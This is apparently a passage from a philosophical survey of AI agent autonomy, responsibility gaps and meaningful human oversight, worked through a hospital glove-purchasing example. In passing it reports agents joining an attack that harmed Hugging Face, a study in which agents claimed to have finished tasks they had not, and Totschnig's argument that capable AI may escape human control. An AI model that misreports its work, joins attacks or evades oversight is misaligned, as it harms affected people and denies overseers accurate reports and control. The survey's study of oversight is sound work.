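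Their stronger point is that training resembles an oppressive upbringing, because it imposes values that the system cannot critically revise. The comparison is imperfect, since oppression suppresses what someone might otherwise have valued, and before training there is no one with values to suppress. Such an upbringing also does not always rob a person of autonomy, because some people later question what they were taught. The inability to revise values seems to be what matters, and recent evidence has weakened this part of their case the least.

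This ability may come in degrees. Michael Wheeler's chapter *Autonomy* describes Margaret Boden's account, in which a system is more autonomous the more its own experience shapes its behaviour, the more its inner mechanisms organise themselves, and the more it can reflect on and modify those mechanisms. Wheeler thinks a fully autonomous agent would also need a plan for its life that it could adapt to new evidence. He adds that explaining what makes such a plan the agent's own would require an account of what a self is.

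### Could an agent change its final goal?

Formosa and colleagues judge existing systems, whereas Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, asks whether any artificial agent could ever decide its own final goal, the goal for whose sake it pursues all the others. Many writers on the long-term risks of AI think none could. They reason that a rational agent judges every action by its final goal, including the action of changing that goal. Since the change would make the current goal less likely to be achieved, the agent will never make it. In Nick Bostrom's example, an AI that starts with the goal of making paper clips becomes vastly more intelligent, keeps that goal, and turns the universe into paper clips. People sometimes change their deepest aims, but defenders of the argument reply that human minds are too muddled to have had a truly final goal.

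Totschnig objects that the argument treats an agent's goals as separate from its understanding of the world, when that understanding determines what the goals mean. For example, it is unclear whether a bent piece of wire still counts as a paper clip once there is no paper left and no one to clip it. A precise technical description doesn't settle such questions for good, because its terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Similarly, if robots took over surgery and needed sterile covers for their grippers, the purchasing agent would have to work out whether those covers were surgical gloves.

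He also argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that anyone has reason to pursue a goal only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it.

This second step is doubtful. A person can understand the rules of a religion and feel no obligation to follow them, and an AI might likewise know that nothing justifies its goal and still pursue it. If it does care whether its goals are justified, that concern most likely came from training. It would then be revising its goals to serve a motive that others had given it, which is goal autonomy.

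Totschnig doesn't claim that such an AI exists, though, and his argument requires only that one be possible. The argument he attacks also assumes a single, well-defined final goal. A language model trained on huge numbers of texts and many kinds of reward may not have one, so the argument gives little assurance that such a model's aims will stay the same. Totschnig concludes that we need not fear the paper-clip AI but cannot expect to keep an AI of human or greater ability under our control.

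### From having reasons to having moral reasons

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, a later paper with the same title as Hooker's, are more hopeful. They think we should fear machines that are merely independent of us, and that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
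2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply necessary conditions for reasons to be coherent.
4. Therefore no autonomous action is unethical.

The first premise separates actions from behaviour. A hiccup has causes but no reasons, whereas someone who holds his breath to stop the hiccups has a reason, even if a poor one. Hooker and Kim add that the output of a robot's neural network is also only a cause of what the robot does. An autonomous robot would have to produce reasons that we could test.

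The third premise is based on the idea that a reason's validity cannot depend on who has it. They derive a generalization principle from this: I must be able to rationally believe that my reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted as I do. Suppose I lie because it is convenient to deceive someone. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and my reason for lying would disappear.

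But we can explain an action without coherence of this kind. If a man tells his boss that the train was late, the fact that he had overslept explains the lie. The lie involves a contradiction only if deciding to lie means deciding that everyone should lie, and he can deny that he has decided that. He has to accept that other people in his position would have the same reason to lie, but he can still hope that they won't act on it, just as a chess player can see that her opponent has an excellent reason to take her queen and hope that he doesn't notice. Having reasons commits an agent to some consistency, but deriving morality from that consistency requires the further premise that to choose for oneself is to legislate for everyone. An agent can reject that premise and still act for reasons.

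The principle would also permit much that we might want to forbid. The purchasing agent chose the new supplier based on its listing. If every buyer did the same, most of the gloves would presumably still arrive on time, so the order seems to satisfy the principle. It violates the principle only if the agent should have foreseen that suppliers would then stop writing honest listings. Hooker himself says that ethics places only fairly modest constraints on behaviour.

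The conclusion also has an odd consequence for blame. If unethical behaviour is not action, then a fraudster who spends a year planning his fraud is not acting, any more than a man with hiccups is, and we could not blame either of them. Henry Sidgwick raised a similar difficulty for Kant in the nineteenth century. Hooker and Kim seem to be describing ideal autonomy, while blame requires only basic autonomy. By their standard, agents that joined the July attack while calling it unethical were not acting autonomously, even though the attack harmed Hugging Face.

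### What it would take to blame the agent

Motive autonomy would not be enough to make an agent blameworthy. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is conscious and acts with a purpose, but moral requirements do not apply to it. Even if its tastes changed over the years through its own experience, it would not deserve blame.

Motive autonomy is not clearly necessary for blame either. A shopkeeper who grew up greedy and never thought about it is still to blame for cheating her customers, because she could have recognised a reason not to cheat and acted on it. Blame therefore seems to depend less on where a motive came from than on whether the agent can understand and respond to reasons against acting on it.

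Formosa and colleagues take their account of that understanding from Kenneth Himma. On what he calls the standard view, a moral agent can deliberate rationally and recognise moral requirements, such as the wrongness of stealing, and both abilities require consciousness. Formosa and colleagues leave open whether a system without consciousness could be a moral agent in a limited sense, which would require it to identify and weigh moral considerations in a wide range of new situations. A toaster with a light that warns of a hot surface does not qualify, since its designer did the moral thinking. A purchasing agent that can explain why torn gloves endanger patients is harder to judge, because it may only be reproducing patterns in its training data. It would be better evidence if the danger to patients changed what the agent bought in situations unlike any in that data.

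A blameworthy agent must arguably also be able to answer for what it did. When we blame someone, we expect her to recognise the act as hers, explain it, and perhaps regret it and make amends. After the glove order, the hospital could start the agent again, show it the log and get a well-written apology to the patient. But the agent would probably have written much the same apology if the log had been forged. The software company might have replaced the model by then, and thousands of copies of it might be running elsewhere, so it isn't obvious which of them should apologise. Whether the law could treat an agent as a person is a separate question, since companies are legal persons without having minds.

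Hooker would drop the question. He thinks that causes outside their control determine what people and machines do, so it makes little sense to call either responsible. In his view, we should look for incentives that lead to better behaviour. Retraining the purchasing agent might well prevent another bad order, but this is similar to repairing a lift, and the patient may want more than that.

Even an agent that met all these conditions might have an excuse for the glove order, because nobody had told it about the hospital's vetting rule.

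## The argument that autonomous agents leave no one responsible

The patient who developed an infection may want someone to blame for the choice of glove supplier. If the purchasing agent cannot deserve blame and every person involved has a good excuse, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that it seems fitting to hold someone responsible for the harm but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. Not every harm that is nobody's fault creates such a gap. If lightning had burned down the storeroom, for example, nobody would have felt that someone ought to be blamed.

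Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, probably gave the problem its name. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used a similar argument against autonomous weapons.

### Why learning machines seem different

Responsibility for what an ordinary machine does depends on who controls it. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so she can predict the results of using it and accepts responsibility for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. In Matthias's example, someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

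This arrangement breaks down when a machine learns during use. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. It drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. A lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower might also leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the long wait was not a defect in the usual sense.

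Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft did not malfunction. It bombed them deliberately, perhaps because its software calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous weapon can by definition make choices they did not predict. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Sparrow rules out holding the machine responsible because we would have to be able to punish it, and punishment must make the offender suffer. We could cut off its power or dock its wages, but this would be punishment only if we would owe the machine compensation upon learning that it was innocent.

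Together, Matthias and Sparrow give us this argument:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. No human has enough control over what an autonomous learning system does, or enough foresight of it.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore, when such a system causes harm, no one deserves blame for what it did.

Matthias supplies the first two premises and Sparrow adds the third, but they draw different lessons from the conclusion. Matthias thinks we cannot do without learning machines, so moral practice and the law must deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

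The conclusion covers only the system's own part in a harm, so it does not clear the company that sold the bad gloves.

### From action to motive

The third premise weakens as agents gain autonomy over their motives as well as their actions. It makes little sense to blame an agent that only chooses steps within someone else's plan, but it makes more sense to blame one that forms its own concerns, provided it can also understand moral reasons and respond to them.

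The second premise becomes stronger over the same range. If the procurement office had written out the whole plan, it could have foreseen roughly what the agent would buy. It could foresee much less if the agent chose its own goals, and even less if the agent's concerns could change.

If there is a gap, we should therefore expect it somewhere in the middle. Sparrow illustrates this with child soldiers. A child with a gun makes real decisions, so the adults who sent him do not fully control what he does, but he does not understand enough to be responsible himself. Sparrow thinks that machines could easily reach this middle range and might never advance beyond it. An agent could acquire motives of its own without any moral understanding, and the third premise would then be as strong as ever.

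Sparrow also claims that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions, which is too strong. A shopkeeper who puts a man she knows is a thief in charge of the till shares the blame if he steals from it, even though he made the decision himself.

### Control over a risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejected the second premise in 2019. He defines a commander's control by what would happen, across relevantly similar situations, if the commander gave or withheld an order. He argues that if a commander can choose between deploying a weapon that risks causing harm and not deploying it, which carries no risk, he controls whether the weapon does harm, even though he does not control whom it hits. Similarly, a killer who leaves it to chance which of two people dies is responsible for the death.

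Himmelreich discusses the control condition but not the knowledge condition. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer consider both, and argue that our everyday ideas about accountability are adequate for the new machines. They see no responsibility gap when someone uses a machine she knows to be unpredictable. If she took an unreasonable risk, she was reckless or negligent and deserves blame. Harm that results from a reasonable risk is an accident, for which it no longer seems fitting to blame anyone.

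The procurement office fits this description fairly well. Although it could not have predicted the glove order, it could have predicted that an agent free to use any supplier would eventually use a bad one. The hospital had a vetting rule for that reason, and the office could have switched on the supplier restriction. An article on AIhub argues more generally that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from human decisions about training, permissions and deployment.

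Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He says that knowing 97% of lifts perform close to their best doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help us decide who is responsible for one. He accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but considers this separate from responsibility for the executive's half-hour wait. Blame for taking a risk is different from blame for what comes of it, but we often blame people for both. Someone who throws bricks off a roof for fun cannot predict who will be walking past, but if he injures someone, he is to blame for the injury as well as for the throwing.

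Sparrow concedes in reply that unpredictability alone does not remove responsibility. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land off target, and he remains responsible if it does. Sparrow argues that a truly autonomous weapon is different because it chooses its target. He notes that sending a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height, but that the adults would still not control the child.

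The weapon's choice doesn't seem to excuse the officer, though, unless the weapon can be blamed in his place. If the weapon is more reliable than a bomb, the officer has a better excuse, but only because he took a smaller risk.

A narrower worry remains about whether the people responsible deserve enough blame to match what the agent did. Suppose the officer took a tiny and reasonable risk, and the aircraft then killed fifty surrendering soldiers for a reason that would have sent a human pilot to prison. Calling this an accident seems inadequate. Far more blame seems fitting for the killing than any the officer deserves. The glove order is an easier case, because leaving off the supplier restriction was careless in much the same way as the purchase was.

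Present agents also differ from Matthias's machines, which keep learning while people use them. The model in the purchasing agent stopped learning when the software company finished training it. But Matthias's second reason for doubting that programmers have control also applies to present agents. A neural network does not store what it has learned as rules that someone can read and correct. Its makers have to test it and watch what it does, and no test could include every supplier's listing.

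### Responsibility without blame

Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that a responsibility gap exists. He relies on David Shoemaker's view that there are several kinds of responsibility, so when one is missing the others may remain. The hospital director, for example, still owes the patient an explanation. People can agree to take responsibility for a machine, and they can respond to the machine itself by correcting it or withdrawing it from use. An organisation can also decide in advance who will answer if something goes wrong.

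Defenders of the gap can reply that this changes the subject, because their argument was about blame. The reply works better for Sparrow than for Matthias, who says at the start of his paper that calling someone responsible may mean either that she should be able to explain herself or that others may rightly feel resentment, gratitude or similar attitudes towards her. In 1962 the philosopher P. F. Strawson called these the reactive attitudes. Oimann and Tollon suggest in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of the dispute is an old one about how important these attitudes are to responsibility.

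If they are central, the director's explanation leaves something out. The patient may accept it and still feel resentment that nobody deserves. If explanation and repair matter most, the leftover resentment is unpleasant but does not show that any responsibility is missing. Tigard seems right that people can get most of what they need after a harm without a culprit, but this does not show that there is always a culprit.

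### Four different gaps

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci addressed the same variety in 2021 by distinguishing four responsibility gaps. The examples in the right-hand column apply their distinctions to the hospital.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone who might be at fault has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their conduct to one another | The supply manager cannot tell a surgeon why the department had these gloves |
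| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to get an explanation from public bodies | A public hospital cannot tell an inspector why it chose this supplier |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duties, and their ability and motivation to fulfil them | No one realises that vetting new suppliers is still part of their job |

Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about the first. The other three can exist even when someone is clearly to blame, and machine learning is not their only cause. For example, a confidential contract with the software company could prevent the hospital from explaining a purchase even if the agent followed simple written rules.

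The remedies differ too. A good record of why the agent chose the supplier would help with both kinds of accountability, but it might show that everybody had behaved reasonably. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing whole systems, including the people in them, for meaningful human control. This requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a suitably placed human.

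The glove case probably did not involve a culpability gap, because the procurement office had been careless. It certainly involved a gap in active responsibility, because nobody noticed that vetting suppliers was no longer anyone's duty.

### Would a gap be bad?

Peter Königs asked in 2022 why anyone should worry about responsibility gaps. He thinks those who claim these gaps exist have not made clear when they occur, and that two common reasons for fearing them are weak.

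One of these is about consequences. Developers and deployers may become careless if nobody is ever to blame for what machines do. But blame is not the only thing that makes people careful. A law that makes a hospital pay for harm regardless of fault also gives it a reason to check its suppliers. And a safe enough machine could reduce harm overall, even if nobody were to blame for some of the harm that remained.

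The other reason is Sparrow's claim that in a just war we owe it even to our enemies that someone accept responsibility for killing them, or at least be capable of being held responsible. Otherwise, he argues, we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. Pointing to better consequences does not answer this claim, because it is about respect.

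But the argument may prove less than Sparrow wants. He accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave no one responsible, and condemns only weapons that typically have this effect. An officer who agreed beforehand to answer for a weapon could give the victims' relatives much of what they are owed. Sparrow objects that we might then punish officers for things they did not control, but an officer can explain, apologise and lose his command without going to prison.

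In 2016, John Danaher described a different danger, the retribution gap. When something terrible happens, people want to see a wrongdoer punished. If a robot caused the harm, they may find no suitable target, because the robot cannot deserve punishment and its makers may not have done anything wrong enough to deserve it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this lack of a target the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots.

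Danaher's gap depends on human psychology, so it could persist even if everyone accepted the philosophical argument that nobody was to blame. He feared that people would look for scapegoats. The hospital's supply manager would be a convenient one, since her name is on the task and the order sat unread in her log. Danaher also saw an opportunity for people who think the law should care less about retribution.

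In 2022 Danaher went further and argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome, though he does not claim that all are. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will fail one of them whatever she does, and may feel guilty for years. Delegating such a choice to a machine could spare people that burden.

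However, delegation may only move the choice. If the hospital tells the machine to favour patients with the best chance of survival, the people who wrote that rule have made the tragic choice in advance. They may find it easier to bear because they never meet the patients, which could be a mercy or a way to avoid thinking about the choice. Organisations would also have an incentive to call ordinary choices tragic. The gloves case was not tragic, because checking a supplier's references would not have wronged anyone.

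### When no single party could have prevented the harm

The critics' best reply to the second premise was that some human could have avoided the harm by refusing the risk. It is less obvious that anyone could have done so when several parties each control part of the system. AIhub lists this distributed causation as one source of an "accountability vacuum", along with the speed of autonomous systems and gaps in legal and ethical norms.

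Several papers from 2025 study responsibility gaps mathematically. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) examines a gap that can arise among ordinary adults when a decision-making procedure leaves no single participant responsible for the outcome. The paper distinguishes this from the gap Matthias described, which arises because a machine is not a moral agent.

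In these papers, an agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. An outcome for which nobody is responsible belongs to the responsibility gap. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, write this as a formula. Suppose that *n* parties act once each, in order, and that each knows what the earlier ones did. Let *vᵢ* be the action of party *i*, and let *γ* be the condition that no harm occurs. Then party *i* is responsible when

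¬*γ* ∧ ∃*vᵢ* ∀*vᵢ*₊₁ … ∀*vₙ* *γ*

The first part means that harm occurred. The rest means that, given what the earlier parties had done, party *i* could have taken an action that would have prevented harm whatever the later parties did.

Suppose the hospital had used the supplier restriction. To keep out bad suppliers, the software company must make sure the filter works, and the hospital must keep the list of approved suppliers up to date. If either fails, bad gloves get through.

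| | Hospital updates the list | Hospital neglects the list |
|---|---|---|
| Company's filter works | No harm | Harm |
| Company's filter is broken | Harm | Harm |

If the company and the hospital act without knowing what the other has done, neither is responsible for any of the three harmful outcomes. Neither could have guaranteed safety on its own, because safety required both a working filter from the company and an updated list from the hospital.

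Now suppose that the company acts first and the hospital can see whether the filter works. If the filter works and the hospital neglects the list, the hospital is responsible, because updating the list at that point would have guaranteed safety. If the filter is broken, no one is responsible, because the hospital can do nothing and the company could never have guaranteed safety alone. The number of outcomes for which no one is responsible therefore falls from three to two.

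This verdict is strange, because most of us would blame a company that shipped a broken filter. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, discuss a real procedure with the same structure, in which a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a state board and the governor support it. They point out another form of responsibility, "seeing to it", which applies to anyone whose action made the outcome certain. The company is responsible by that standard whenever its filter is broken.

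The model's standard comes from the principle, which Frankfurt attacked in 1969, that a person is responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. Even the principle's supporters treat it only as a necessary condition for responsibility, whereas the model treats a strong version of it as both necessary and sufficient. A gap in the model therefore concerns only who had the power to guarantee safety, and any conclusion about blame needs further argument.

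### Closing the gap by design

*Higher-Order Responsibility* offers one way to find someone responsible in the remaining cases. If the company had made the filter work, any later harm would have been the hospital's responsibility. The company could have guaranteed that there would be no gap, so it is second-order responsible, meaning responsible for the gap itself. The paper proves that if *n* parties each act once in sequence, and some combination of actions would have avoided the harm, someone is always responsible at some order up to *n*. The result is less comforting at higher orders, since third-order responsibility is responsibility for the fact that nobody was second-order responsible.

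Another way to ensure that someone is responsible is to combine powers. If the hospital ran both the filter and the list, it could guarantee safety alone and would be responsible for every failure. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) shows how to redistribute control so that at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. It proves that if any redistribution achieves this, one with only *k* agents does, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding it. The paper treats the overlap as a safeguard because if one of two responsible agents goes wrong, the other can still prevent the harm.

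Other papers treat the same overlap as a fault, since two responsible parties can each blame the other. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) shows that when two agents make a decision, they can avoid diffusion only if one of them decides alone. Naumov and Tao reach a similar result about gaps in responsibility for yes-or-no decisions. When everyone can see the earlier moves, someone is always responsible for the answer only if every possible course of events includes a point at which one agent could have guaranteed whichever answer it chose. They call such a procedure an elected dictatorship.

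In one example, a dean hands an unpopular decision to a committee of three. The members vote by paper ballot, so none of them can guarantee either result, and none is responsible. The dean is responsible for whatever they decide, because he could have decided it himself. A hospital that hands its purchasing to software is in much the same position.

Naumov and Tao describe Bob, who has to draw one of two straws without seeing which is short. He could have drawn the other one, but it would be unfair to hold him responsible, so responsibility also requires knowing which strategy would work. The supply manager did not know about the glove order. The procurement office didn't either, but it could have prevented the order anyway by switching on the restriction, which would have ruled out every unvetted supplier. The manual explained how to do this. On this point the model supports Himmelreich's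 position over Matthias's, because a person can know how to prevent a kind of harm without being able to predict any instance of it.

Checking a large system for responsibility gaps may be impractical. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* shows that, when a compact logical formula describes the system, the problem is in a class that computer scientists believe has no efficient general solution. The algorithm in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* is efficient because it starts from a complete map of the possible decisions, which can be far larger than the formula.

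The model also treats software as an agent like any other. The purchasing agent could have chosen a different supplier, so it may be counterfactually responsible for the torn gloves. If it were the only party with that power, the procedure would have no gap by the model's definition, but Matthias and Sparrow would still find one. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. This does not follow from their theorems, and they do not say how to divide responsibility between the two.

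## Responsibility that is fixed before the agent acts

Several philosophers think choices about how to set up an agent and what to hand over to it determine who is responsible for what it later does. The procurement office's decision to leave the supplier restriction off is one such choice. On these views, a person can be responsible for an act she neither approved nor foresaw.

Many of them rely on the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that humans should keep meaningful control over the use of force, but they had no detailed account of what this required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a person can have control without being close to the act, and that being present is not enough, since a soldier who presses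 a button whenever a light comes on may have too little information to influence what matters.

"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. Tracking adapts Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process behind an action respond to reasons, and tracing adapts their requirement that the process be the person's own. The paper counts the machine as part of that process and applies both conditions to the whole system of people, software and rules.

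### Tracking

A system tracks a person's reasons if it would have behaved differently had those reasons been different. The test comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which I know that it is raining only if I would not believe it on a dry day. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the test with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The program did well, but it had learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so its good record did not prove that it was tracking the right reasons.

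A system under meaningful human control has to track both the relevant facts and the relevant people's moral reasons. We can test whether the purchasing agent did this by changing one thing at a time. If the new supplier had promised delivery in ten days instead of two, the agent would presumably have looked for another supplier, so it tracked the hospital's need for speed. If the hospital had abolished its vetting rule the day before, the agent would have bought the same gloves, so it did not track the hospital's reasons for vetting. If the gloves had been excellent but the listing the same, it would have placed the same order, so it tracked the listing rather than the quality of the gloves.

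The agent would not have needed to understand vetting to track it. With the restriction on, the agent would have stopped buying from any supplier removed from the approved list, and only the staff who kept the list would have needed to understand vetting. Changing the agent's surroundings can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if it had separate lanes.

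A system that tracks human reasons may be tracking bad ones. A commander may knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war because she wants the military advantage. The weapon then tracks her bad reasons, and she is clearly to blame for the attack. The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons a system should track. The hospital's finance director may want cheap gloves and its surgeons thick ones, and engineering cannot settle which of them the agent should follow.

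### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly direct moral reactions at her because of those effects.

A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of his own earlier decision to drink, but when a complex machine is involved, responsibility may trace back to someone else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic system for avoiding collisions. Before flying, he should check that the system will let him do what he ought to do, or have others check it. If he neglects this and the system later prevents him from avoiding a crash, he may be responsible. If he reasonably relied on engineers who had not done their job, they may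 be responsible. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks feasible.

One person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but think the army is responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Then nobody meets the tracing condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap. The hospital came close to such a gap. The software company knew what the agent could do with the restriction off, but could regard purchasing as the customer's responsibility. The supply manager may have felt responsible for the gloves while assuming the agent used only approved suppliers.

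The procurement office seems to meet the tracing condition, since it knew the vetting rule, had the manual and was in charge of purchasing. But it may never have put these facts together. If "in a position to understand" covers anyone who owns a manual, the condition is very easy to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set a stricter standard. They think tracing should ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, and they call for training as well as rules. By that standard, nobody at the hospital had meaningful control of small orders. The office may still have been at fault for not understanding a system it had chosen to use. The army that did not train its commanders could be at fault in the same way.

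### Near and distant reasons

A system can respond to some of a person's reasons and ignore others. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) ranks reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. An intention to steer right is near to the act, a plan to drive home is more distant, and values and social norms are more distant still. Distant reasons tend to come earlier and to be more complex, and they take effect through nearer ones, as a plan to go home does through the intention to turn at each junction. The ranking depends on this order and not on the delay before the system acts, so a steering command to a vehicle on Mars is still a near reason even if the vehicle responds fourteen minutes later.

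The main example is a fatal accident in 2016 involving a Tesla in its "autopilot" mode. The car responded to the driver's immediate intentions, so he could still have braked or steered. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not carry out that plan once he stopped watching the road. It failed to detect a lorry crossing in front of it. It also could not detect that he was not going to intervene, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings. A car that slows, merges and gives way correctly throughout a trip could still fail the trip's purpose if it chose a fast route for someone who wanted a safe one.

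Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control. A car that could recognise an inattentive driver and stop would do more by itself, but it would also respond better to the driver's reasons.

Their order of reasons partly matches the four levels at which an agent can decide:

| Level of autonomy | Kind of human reason | Driving | Buying gloves |
|---|---|---|---|
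| Action | Near intention | Brake now | Send this order |
| Plan | Plan | Take the motorway | Use another supplier during the delay |
| Goal | Plan | Get home | Keep gloves in stock |
| Motive | Value | Safety | The welfare of patients |
| No equivalent | Norm | Stop and help after an accident | Vet new suppliers |

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use "plan" for both the destination and the route, so their levels do not separate goals from means. Norms fit the levels even less well. The vetting rule is a distant reason, because the hospital adopted it for general purposes long before the order, yet it governs a single step in a purchase.

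The two schemes also differ in that one sorts people's reasons and the other sorts an agent's decisions. When an agent has much plan autonomy, there may be no near human reason for it to track, since nobody at the hospital had any intention about that supplier. Control then has to come from the distant reasons. Motive autonomy would threaten even that control, because the agent's concerns could change while everyone at the hospital still wanted the same things.

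Reasons at different distances can conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a simple policy under which the system acts on the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, John is on his way home and tries to accelerate past an accident, but his car pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the duty to rescue is more distant than his plan for the evening. They accept that other policies are possible, and distance is a poor guide to importance. For example, a hospital's five-year plan to cut costs is more distant than a surgeon's request this morning for gloves that don't tear. We could answer that patient safety, as a value, is more distant than either, but the agent can give it priority only if someone has told the agent about it.

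### Writing the rules in advance

A new human buyer would have learned about vetting from colleagues, and would probably have asked. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people who delegate to an AI agent cannot count on the agent to do either, so they have to make their distant reasons explicit before it starts.

Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approved each reply, she might as well write them all herself. If she reviewed only the overall results, she would find some harms too late. The agent might decline one meeting after another, each for a good reason, until its refusals had fallen mostly on students who needed supervision. She would never have wanted this, but she could not have seen it from any single refusal.

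Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. The hospital's might have read as follows:

- **Purposes:** keep gloves that meet the specification in stock.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** buy only from approved suppliers.
- **Considerations:** the safety of patients matters more than price or speed.
- **Escalation triggers:** ask a named person if an order exceeds 10,000 euros, or if no approved supplier can deliver before the stock runs out.

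The actual instructions set no boundary on suppliers, did not rank the considerations and included only the first trigger. Escalation triggers bring a person back into the decision while the agent is working, so Baum and colleagues see their proposal as adding to intervention during the act rather than replacing it.

Nobody can write a complete agenda at the first attempt, because how much one reason counts often depends on others. For example, the research leader may let the agent decline requests from journalists, until one comes from an old collaborator who is writing for a newspaper. She therefore has to inspect what the agent did, work out what the agenda left out, and revise it. To support this, the technology must be able to represent reasons that have exceptions, produce records that a person can read and compare with the agenda, and put revisions into effect promptly.

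Baum and colleagues concede that present agents do not seem to meet these demands. They cite, among other evidence, the study by Shapira and colleagues, in which agents sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They conclude that people should postpone a high-risk use if it requires this kind of oversight and the technology cannot support it.

### Answering without being at fault

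Baum and colleagues also base a theory of responsibility on the agenda. They start from the duties of a role, such as a surgeon's duty to guard against harm during an operation. They claim that, for a person who deploys an agent, guarding against harm *consists in* writing, monitoring and revising the agenda. After a harm, we should therefore ask whether her agenda and inspections were adequate to her role. We need not ask whether she foresaw or controlled the particular act.

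The middle step of the argument seems too strong, because the hospital could also have tested a few gloves from every new batch. That precaution is unrelated to the agent's instructions and might have protected the patient just as well. The conclusion about what to ask after a harm still holds if we count both kinds of precaution.

Suppose the agenda was sound, the principal read the records and did everything else well, but the agent still caused harm. Baum and colleagues say that she is strictly answerable, an idea that co-author Maximilian Kiener had developed earlier. "Strict" has its legal sense, so she can be answerable without being at fault, just as some offences require no proof of intention or negligence. She owes an answer, but this does not mean she deserves blame. Her answer may be a justification, an excuse, a denial that the agent caused the harm, or an argument that her role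 did not require her to prevent it. If none of these is available, she can acknowledge what happened and apologise.

The people whose interests her role should protect have the power to demand this answer. The infected patient would keep that power even if the hospital could not reconstruct why the agent chose its supplier.

David Shoemaker has objected to answerability without fault. He thinks people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, which they lack when a harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that a person who could not respond to those reasons at the moment of the act may still have had a chance to respond earlier, by taking precautions. This reply works when the *type* of harm is familiar, as bad supplies were to the procurement office. If nobody had imagined that type of harm, there was no earlier opportunity either, and Shoemaker's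 objection still stands.

### Four ways for oversight to fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures, which also help to identify who must answer. The examples apply them to the hospital.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who must answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The principal | Nobody writes down the vetting rule |
| Translation | The system cannot put the agenda into a form the agent can use | The provider | The software turns "approved suppliers only" into a mild preference |
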